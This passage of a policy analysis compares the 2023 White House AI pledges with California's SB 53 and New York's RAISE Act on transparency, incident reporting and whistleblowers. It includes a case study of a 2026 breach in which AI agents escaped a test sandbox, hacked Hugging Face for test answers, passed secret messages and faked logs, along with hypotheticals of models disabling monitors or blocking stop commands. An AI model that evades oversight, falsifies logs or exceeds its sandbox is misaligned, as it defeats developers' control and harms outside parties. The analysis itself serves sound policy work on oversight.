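A large frontier developer could probably comply by publishing far less than either company did. After the seven basic facts, it might write: "We assessed biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. The model did not reach our thresholds. One outside company took part. We applied our standard safeguards." If those sentences were accurate and the framework required nothing more, the attorney general would have little to object to. Pledge 6 would still call for the developer to report limitations, bias and the results of adversarial tests.

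This gap supports the fear that a legal minimum could lower the standard. Before the laws, a company deciding how much to publish could look to the pledges and to its rivals' best reports. Now its lawyers can point to a shorter, official list of required disclosures. Competitive pressure might then lead the company to publish less, because evaluations take time and unflattering results can reduce sales.

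SB 53 does little to counter that pressure. Under the law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. The clause suggests that legislators saw the list as a minimum and hoped for more, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The RAISE Act does not include this encouragement.

Voluntary reporting was already poor before the laws took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that major developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the two averages are not perfectly comparable because the index changed some of its questions and companies. Companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but disclosed less about their methods, outside involvement and whether anyone else could reproduce the results.

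*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a review of 100 model cards. More than 90 percent included the technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Smaller developers' reports under the state laws could have a similar imbalance, since the seven basic facts are nearly all about the product.

Anthropic supported SB 53 by warning that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete, as quoted in *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A shared minimum reduces that incentive because a company that publishes its risk findings knows that its largest rivals must publish something too. The minimum does not protect the optional parts of a report, such as tests for bias.

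Some evidence suggests that legal deadlines lead companies to publish more. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. This evidence concerns frameworks rather than reports on individual models, and the European rules may have mattered more than the state laws.

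The September 2026 system cards show no sign that companies are cutting their reports toward the legal minimum. Eight months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was still publishing bias tests, which the law does not require, and OpenAI was reporting on health advice and on safeguards for users under 18. Two cards from leading companies are a small sample, and Anthropic had publicly supported the law. A better test would be a report from a developer that was short of money, or from one whose new model had performed badly on an optional evaluation.

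The minimum is more likely to help than to harm, because the practice it might weaken was voluntary and already uneven. Its clearest benefit is in cases like Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a frontier model must publish at least a summary of the catastrophic risks on the day of release, instead of promising a report later. The benefit is much smaller for models from smaller developers, whose reports need not mention safety, and there is none for models below the computing threshold.

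A stronger reporting requirement might also have failed to pass in 2025, leaving no requirement at all. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of developments through June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that disclosure changes conduct only when combined with enforcement and performance standards. Customers, insurers or journalists might react to a worrying transparency report, but neither statute requires a good result before a model is released.

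Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal law that would let agencies turn the best industry practices into binding standards. California has no agency that can do this for transparency reports. New York's DFS office could use its power over publication requirements to ask for significant limitations or adversarial test results, both of which the signers promised in 2023, without an amendment to the act.

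## From sharing information to reporting incidents

A transparency report describes a model at release, but safety problems can be discovered at any time. A tester may find a way around a model's safeguards, or a model already in use may do something dangerous. In pledge 2, the companies promised to work toward sharing information about such problems with each other and with governments. The two state laws instead require each developer to report certain events to a state office.

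### The forum the companies promised

The firmest part of pledge 2 in the White House text is a commitment to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" to develop and adopt shared safety standards and best practices. The forum "can facilitate" sharing information on advances in capabilities, emerging risks, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. The companies also agreed to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia, "as appropriate". A signer could arguably have kept the pledge by joining a forum and contributing very little to it.

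The main result was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit launched in July 2023, the same month as the pledges. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, six of the seven original signers. Inflection and the nine companies that signed later are not members, but the pledge lets signers use a different forum.

The Frontier Model Forum did not announce a formal agreement for sharing information until March 2025, twenty months after its launch (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It had spent the previous year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Antitrust law was one concern, because competitors that exchange information risk accusations of collusion. Before then, the Forum arranged some briefings, for example to alert other companies' researchers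 when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data;
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain unauthorized access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking skills or the ability to act autonomously.

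Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a member that learns a rival's model has become much better at hacking may design a safety test for that skill, but may not use the information to build a more competitive product.

According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member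 firms". It doesn't describe any of the improvements, so outsiders have little basis for judging them.

The Forum's agreement is narrower than pledge 2. It leaves out most of the "trust and safety risks" in the pledge's title, and only member companies take part. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. But its executive director told a House subcommittee that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels with the federal government, including with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

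Some members are also planning a separate body for the shared standards that pledge 2 mentions. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

### From sharing to reporting

The Frontier Model Forum brief distinguishes sharing information from reporting incidents. Sharing is continuous and voluntary, and participants both give and receive information. Reporting is usually a legal duty triggered by a specific event, and the information goes only from a company to an authority. In Pledge 2, companies promised to share information, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act require incident reporting.

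Neither law requires developers to share information with each other. Suppose a company's testers find a series of prompts that gets past the safeguards of every leading model. A Forum member could share the discovery with the other five members under their agreement. The state laws would not require the company to report it, because the prompts have hurt nobody and no model has deceived its developer.

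Other developers might never learn of an incident, even if it is reported. In the AGORA copy of SB 53, Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The New York State Senate text allows the DFS office to send them to "other governmental entities". Neither list includes companies running similar models, even though those models may have the same flaw.

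New York's rulemaking clause might allow a small return to information sharing. The DFS office may consider requiring more information from developers, including "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". If the comma is a mistake, the phrase refers to plans for sharing information after an incident, and the office could require developers to describe how they would warn each other, though this would be much weaker than requiring them to give the warnings.

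| Element | Pledge 2 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing between companies | Work toward it, through a forum | No duty | Loosened |
| Telling the government | Work toward it | Report critical safety incidents; large developers also summarize risks from internal use | Tightened |
| Attempts to circumvent safeguards | Named as something to share | No duty, unless a critical safety incident results | Loosened |
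| Shared standards | Develop and adopt them | Large developers describe how they incorporate standards and best practices | Reinterpreted |
| Civil society and academia | Engage with them, as appropriate | No duty | Loosened |

The Forum thinks governments should keep information sharing separate from incident reporting. It warns that broad reporting duties could make serious reports hard to find among the rest, and it prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It also argues that companies will share less if taking part in a forum can lead to a duty to report. For example, a company that learns from a rival how models hide their actions from monitoring might check its own logs and find an incident it has to report, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not receive the warning.

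These are reasonable concerns, although the Forum's members are among the companies most likely to face such duties. The argument's weak point is that the Forum's own channel includes only its six members, so a company could share a near miss with its five competitors without any government learning of it.

Confidentiality is another obstacle to voluntary reports. Meserole asked for clearer rules on when agencies might have to disclose sensitive information that companies volunteer. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, but that exemption doesn't clearly cover a voluntary report of a near miss. A company that wanted to tell Cal OES more than the law requires would have to rely on some other exemption.

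### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, as any one of four kinds of event.

Theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access to or modification of them, counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law doesn't set a minimum number of victims or require the injury to be serious.

The category for catastrophes covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It is unclear whether the harm itself must reach the minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a nerve agent in a subway station. The attack could have killed hundreds, but because of good ventilation only three people fall ill. The developer might argue that a risk of mass death has not materialized when nobody died. The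 state could reply that the dangerous event did happen, and that the word "harm" has no separate minimum. The state's reading would make the category much more useful, since the public would learn little if only completed disasters were recorded.

A loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The laws don't define "loss of control" or specify who must lose it. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model that evades the control of its "developer or user", which suggests that a customer's loss of control could count too. If a model kept a machine running after a factory operator ordered it to stop, and a worker was injured as a result, the incident would probably qualify. If a model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's computers, but nobody was hurt, the incident would not qualify under this category. Pho reports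 that California similarly said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

Only the category for deceptive models requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the model does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

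For example, a company might use a frontier model to maintain its own software. If the model switched off a monitoring program and wrote false log entries to hide this, the company would probably have to report it, provided the behavior showed a greater danger of catastrophe. Switching the program off openly would not count, because the model would have subverted the monitoring without deceiving anyone. Lying to a customer would not count either, because the deception must be against the developer.

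The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, which give the model a reason to deceive in order to see whether it will. It would not apply if a model hid its actions during an ordinary test of its biology knowledge. The developer would still have to decide whether the behavior increased catastrophic risk enough to report, and two companies could reach different conclusions about similar events.

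California may widen these categories. On 18 November 2026, the governor published recommendations to expand incident reporting, which a state agency had prepared in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts. Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues had also concluded that California needed to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to implement the governor's recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

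### Fifteen days or 72 hours

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. The statute doesn't define discovery. An incident may look like an ordinary malfunction until engineers work out what the model did, and a developer could argue that the 15 days began only then.

New York's act leaves less room for that argument. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of either determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The act doesn't specify which applies when the two times differ. The earlier one makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could delay its report by delaying its determination.

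Both laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That authority may not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that in New York, this urgent notice does not replace the 72-hour report. The same is probably true of California's 15-day report, because the two laws connect their deadlines in the same way.

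Suppose that in March 2027 a logistics company uses a frontier model to direct warehouse robots in California and New York. On Monday morning, a robot keeps moving after a supervisor orders it to stop, and it breaks a worker's arm. The company tells the model's developer about the accident but doesn't know the cause. On Wednesday, the developer's engineers discover that the model had blocked the stop command. They also realize that forty other warehouses have the same setup and that another worker could be badly hurt at any moment. The following Monday, the developer's safety committee classifies the event as a loss of control.

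| Moment | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March: the accident, cause unknown | Probably no deadline yet | Probably no deadline yet |
| Wednesday 3 March, noon: engineers find the cause and the continuing danger | Urgent notice by noon on 4 March; full report by 18 March | Urgent notice by noon on 4 March; full report by noon on 6 March |
| Monday 8 March, 10 a.m.: the committee classifies the event | Full report by 23 March, if discovery happened only now | Full report by 10 a.m. on 11 March, if only a formal determination counts |

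On the more natural reading, both deadlines run from Wednesday, so New York's report is due on Saturday, 12 days before California's. If the developer had switched off the model at all forty warehouses within an hour, it could argue that no imminent risk remained and that it owed no urgent notice. It would still have to send both offices a full report because a worker had already been injured.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have analysed the cause or measured the full impact by then. This objection is weaker against these laws because they require only a brief report. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. In the warehouse example, the developer could supply all of this on Wednesday afternoon. The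 developer may amend the report later, but neither law requires it to, even if the first account turns out to be wrong.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due on a regular schedule, even if nothing has gone wrong, so they are closer than incident reports to the continuing exchange in pledge 2. Officials could also learn from them about a powerful model months before the public can use it.

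Both laws set a default reporting schedule of every three months. A developer in California can choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, while one in New York needs the DFS office's approval. New York's office could therefore refuse a request to report once a year. Cal OES could object that a yearly schedule was unreasonable, but the attorney general might have to persuade a court. The difference matters because a developer may train, use and replace more than one model in a year.

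Neither law specifies what a summary must contain or how long it should be. A developer also has nothing to summarize if it made no assessments during the period, though a developer whose framework commits it to assessing every new model would have an assessment to summarize for each one.

California's reporting system is already open. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a secure portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and members of the public can report incidents.

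It is less clear what the state can do with a worrying report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. California's findings nevertheless describe incident reporting as a way for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's equivalent finding refers only to the ability "to monitor effectively", which describes both laws more accurately. The recommendations published by the Governor of California would add a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

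### Who can read the reports

Both laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, so journalists and researchers cannot get them that way. New York's exemption contains a small drafting error. It cites section 1421 for the internal-use summaries, as if the act followed the layout of California's law, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a slip, since the act elsewhere requires a confidential way to submit the summaries.

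Officials in both states can pass the reports on, but New York's have more freedom to do so. New York's DFS office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state attorney general. California's sharing provision covers incident reports and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. California officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before passing on a report, while New York's office "may consider" them.

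California's confidentiality rules could make it harder to compare what a developer tells the state with what it tells the public. If a company told Cal OES in a confidential summary that a model often evaded oversight, then published a reassuring transparency report, the agency's staff might notice the conflict. But the attorney general, the official who can penalize a misleading statement, might not learn of it unless the staff could share the summary.

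The public will get some information from yearly reports. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers. New York's reports begin on 1 January 2028, and the DFS office can include any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

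These reports will be hard to make both anonymous and useful while the laws cover so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. If Cal OES received one report in a year and described a robot accident in a warehouse, readers could probably guess which company was responsible. Pledge 2 promised developers a way to learn from each other's problems, but if Cal OES wrote only that it had reviewed one incident involving loss of control, other developers would learn almost nothing about how to prevent the next one.

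### If a federal reporting rule comes first

Both laws let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule. Cal OES or the DFS office must first designate the rule by regulation. The federal reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and the rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The state then treats a developer as compliant as long as it has declared that it will follow the federal rule and does so.

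A developer that breaks the designated rule also breaks state law. Even a federal guidance document can be the designated rule, so voluntary guidance could become binding on a developer that chose to rely on it in California or New York.

California and New York might not accept the same federal rule. A ten-day deadline, for example, would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours. Cal OES could reasonably designate such a rule, but the DFS office would struggle to call it substantially equivalent.

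New York also requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the DFS office a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports directly after it designates a federal rule. In both states, developers would still have to summarize risks from internal use.

Congress would still need to pass a suitable law, or a federal agency would need to write a suitable rule. Hashim and colleagues describe a revised version of one possible law, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November 2026. It would set a federal floor for AI legislation. Its final reporting terms would determine whether a report under it could replace a state report.

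### Outsiders and insiders who find problems

In Pledge 4, the signers promised to encourage people outside their companies to report weaknesses in systems within scope, including unsafe behavior. They could offer bounties, contests or prizes for responsible disclosure, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty program, which pays researchers who privately report security flaws. The signers acknowledged that a model may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming.

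Neither law requires a reward, so both are looser than the pledge. Their closest substitute is a public reporting channel, but it accepts only critical safety incidents. A student who found a reliable jailbreak could not report it there unless it had already led to such an incident. The state must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Developers must also publish a way to contact them, though they need not reply to a useful report or pay for it.

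SB 53 does more for employees who report problems. Its ban on retaliation protects "covered employees", whose jobs include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on the problem. A large frontier developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel, update them each month on its investigation, and share their reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly.

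The law doesn't make clear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI suggests that the definition could include anyone with responsibility for information security, or only a small part of the safety team. Other employees still have some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law, including SB 53. A sales engineer who reported that the company had hidden a critical safety incident would therefore be protected. The same engineer would need to be a covered employee to be protected for reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no law.

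The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed which whistleblowers the bill protected and which problems they could report. Earlier drafts covered contractors, board members and all employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the outlet that AI companies had worried about disclosures of proprietary information and unfair use of the protections. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk might cause.

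The outlet's comparison table goes too far in describing SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and can report it before anyone gets hurt. Rosenberg's concern about how large the danger must be is stronger. SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports that they expect a model to kill ten people, unless the company has also broken a law.

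The fines for retaliation might also be trivial for a large frontier developer. According to LawAI, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections. A lawsuit by the employee could be more serious, because if the employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

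The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but New York's general law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that this law extends to contractors, whom California leaves out, and that a danger to even one person can be enough. An outside red-teamer who feared that a model would injure a few people might therefore have better protection in New York. However, New York lacks SB 53's anonymous channel inside the company and its duty to give covered employees notice of their rights.

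## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as a test of the wording

The first major test of these reporting rules came in July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, left the closed test environment and reached the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

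Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the source as its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype it never intended to release. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

### Control lost, nobody hurt

SB 53 covers unreleased models, so it could apply to the breach even though a prototype was involved, if the models passed the computing threshold. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm.

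The breach does not fit the category for model weights. OpenAI describes an intrusion into another company's systems, not the theft of its own weights, and even a theft would count only if it led to death or bodily injury.

The loss-of-control category fits much better, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and failed. But it also requires death or bodily injury, so the breach does not qualify.

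The breach comes closer to fitting the category for catastrophes than it first appears. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both. But the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if "harm" in this category has no minimum of its own, the state would still have to show that a catastrophic risk had materialized. That would be hard to argue about stolen test answers. It would be easier if the agents had reached the controls of a power grid and caused a short local blackout before engineers stopped them.

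### The deception category, element by element

The category for deceptive models is the only one that does not require harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its elements within weeks of the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each uncertain.

The wording requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, because the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

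Later evidence points toward deception. METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation in late August. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board, and 700 joined the attack. A false log entry misleads whoever monitors the model, so it fits this element better than an open escape does. OpenAI could still argue that the agents falsified the logs for some other purpose, such as passing the test.

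The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly and consider this element arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words better, because "this behavior" refers to the deception described just before it. KQED's reading would let a developer avoid reporting almost any deception that occurred during a test.

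Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to satisfy. The deception must occur in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that can hack on its own could do more damage in future, but most improvements in capability also increase the damage a model could do. A breach with limited losses and no injuries also falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

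The state could answer by citing OpenAI's own account, in which the company called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that hacking skills measured in tests also apply in real-world settings. The outcome depends heavily on what "increased" is relative to, and the statute sets no baseline. The breach showed more risk than OpenAI had apparently expected when it designed the test. But the models were no more dangerous after the breach than before it, so OpenAI could argue that the incident revealed a risk without increasing it. The word "demonstrates" supports the state's position here, since an event can demonstrate a danger that already existed.

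A report is mandatory only if all the elements hold. The evidence published in August makes the first much more likely than it seemed in July, and there is a good argument for the second, so the case for a mandatory report now depends mainly on catastrophic risk.

### The state's answer

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) disagreed. At a joint hearing of two Assembly committees about AI and cybersecurity on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Cal OES homeland security division, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

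Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published the evidence about the logs, so his statement doesn't settle whether that evidence would change the answer. Cal OES also doesn't make the final decision. The attorney general enforces the reporting duty and has announced an investigation of the breach, and a court could interpret the definition differently from both.

If the deception category did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. Fifteen days from its announcement on 21 July would be 5 August. If OpenAI learned about the falsified logs only during the later investigation, which it reported on 26 August, it could argue for a deadline as late as 10 September. Mission Local reports that the company noticed irregular activity as early as May, so the deadline could be earlier if that activity already met the definition.

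A mandatory report would have given the state very little new information, because OpenAI's public posts already contained more than the brief statement SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still need to know, including how secure the test environment was, whether the instructions strongly pressured the models to succeed, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether there were earlier warnings.

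The voluntary investigation also left some of these questions open. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

New York's RAISE Act would not have given a clearer answer. It was not yet in force, and it defines a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53. So does Illinois's SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena. If the same breach happened in New York in 2027, the parties would have the same argument about deception and risk, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

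### What the pledges would have called for

OpenAI signed the White House pledges in 2023, and the breach fits the wording of pledge 2, which covers emerging risks and attempts to circumvent safeguards. The drafters probably expected people to make those attempts, but the wording doesn't exclude attempts by a model. The pledge also sets no minimum level of harm and makes no exception for evaluations.

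On the same facts, pledge 2 called for OpenAI to share information, while SB 53, as Cal OES reads it, did not. This difference has limited practical value because pledge 2 sets no deadline and names no recipient. OpenAI could have kept the pledge by privately telling the five other members of the Frontier Model Forum several months later. If it had told nobody, critics could have accused it of ignoring the pledge, but they could not have identified the date when OpenAI broke it.

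OpenAI did more than this minimum. It published an account within days of Hugging Face's announcement, updated it twice in July and reported its findings in August. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organization GovAI. None of this shows that the pledge caused the disclosure. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by staying silent.

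The breach also exposed a gap in the eight pledges, none of which concerns keeping a model contained during a test. Pledge 1 treats tests of hacking skills purely as a safety measure. SB 53 does better because it requires a company's framework to address the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

Large developers send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk, which might also have alerted the state to the prototype even without an incident. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict officials from sharing such summaries, because assessments of unreleased models may be the most relevant to national security.

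### Wiener's claim about SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. He told Mission Local that the bill had "multiple state pathways" that could have applied.

The text the legislature passed in August 2024 largely supports him on reporting. It defined an AI safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of four ways, including a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both describe the breach well, and neither required deception or an injury. The definition also had no exception for evaluations. A developer would have had 72 hours to report the incident to the attorney general.

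OpenAI could still have argued under SB 1047 that the behavior was partly at a user's request, since its researchers had instructed the models to hack. But, as KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". A stronger argument is that the breach did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which SB 1047 defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparably grave. The last element of SB 53's deception category is a similar requirement. SB 1047 also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which outsiders could not easily check for an unreleased prototype.

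| Text | Would it have covered the breach? | Who receives the information | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge 2 | Yes, as an emerging risk | Companies and governments, with no recipient named | None |
| SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES; arguable on the later evidence | Cal OES | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, if it had been in force | The same definition as SB 53 | DFS office | 72 hours |
| SB 1047, if it had become law | Probably | Attorney general | 72 hours |

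It is more doubtful whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. But the bill did not require companies to assess a model before using it solely for training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation.

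An auditor might have noticed a weak test environment during a yearly audit if the company's safety protocol covered it. The shutdown control that the bill required would have helped only after someone realized the agents had escaped.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who signed a letter against the bill in 2024, told Mission Local that they did not regret their position. Khanna still prefers federal regulation and wants an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the breach.

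### How early a report should come

Cal OES defends the narrow definition, saying the legislature never meant SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Wiener defended the law in July, telling KQED that he had worked with the governor to write a "meaningful and impactful" bill that Newsom would sign. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated" as threats change.

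Critics answer that the definition defeats the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a company must report only after many people have died or lost a great deal of money, the report will add little to what is already known. They see a similar problem with the deception category, because officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident shows greater danger, until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide.

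Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before lawmakers decide on stricter rules. By that standard, the law did badly in July, even if Cal OES read it correctly. GovAI notes that the public learned about the breach and similar recent incidents only from AI companies, the companies that AI agents had attacked, independent researchers and government evaluators.

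A wider duty would cover some odd cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic voluntarily reported the episode to the government.

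In both this incident and the Hugging Face breach, a model in a test acted on real systems outside the test. This incident alone hardly seems worth an emergency agency's time, but an agency could recognize the pattern early only if it received reports of smaller cases like this one.

The Governor of California refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An agency could probably read dozens of brief reports a year without much difficulty, though a vague definition might lead to many more.

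Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice about a wide range of incidents, including unexpected behavior, advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safety measures, and that the state save its more onerous demands for a narrower group. The state could relax the deadline for most incidents so that engineers could fix the problem first. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to refine the rules and investigate, because officials may not know what to ask until something has gone wrong.

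GovAI would require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. For serious enough events, it recommends independent investigations and rules on which data a company must preserve. It also proposes trying out a "safe harbor" that would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. This might ease the concern that reporting duties make companies less willing to look for problems.

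### Proposals since the breach

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It proposed that the law require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if a model hacked into a system or read confidential data. It also proposed requiring stronger cybersecurity at every stage of development. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

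Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules in 2025. California could reduce the problem by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers. A more basic limitation is that the company learns about an incident from monitoring, but the state does not. Unless the legislature also changed the reporting threshold, OpenAI could monitor its models perfectly and still have no duty to report a similar breach.

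In early September, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, Wiener, Alex Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech, called on leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, with third parties verifying compliance. They did so because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that they do not see the pact as a replacement for government action. Like the 2023 pledges, the pact would rely on voluntary agreement, but it would add the independent verification that the pledges lacked.

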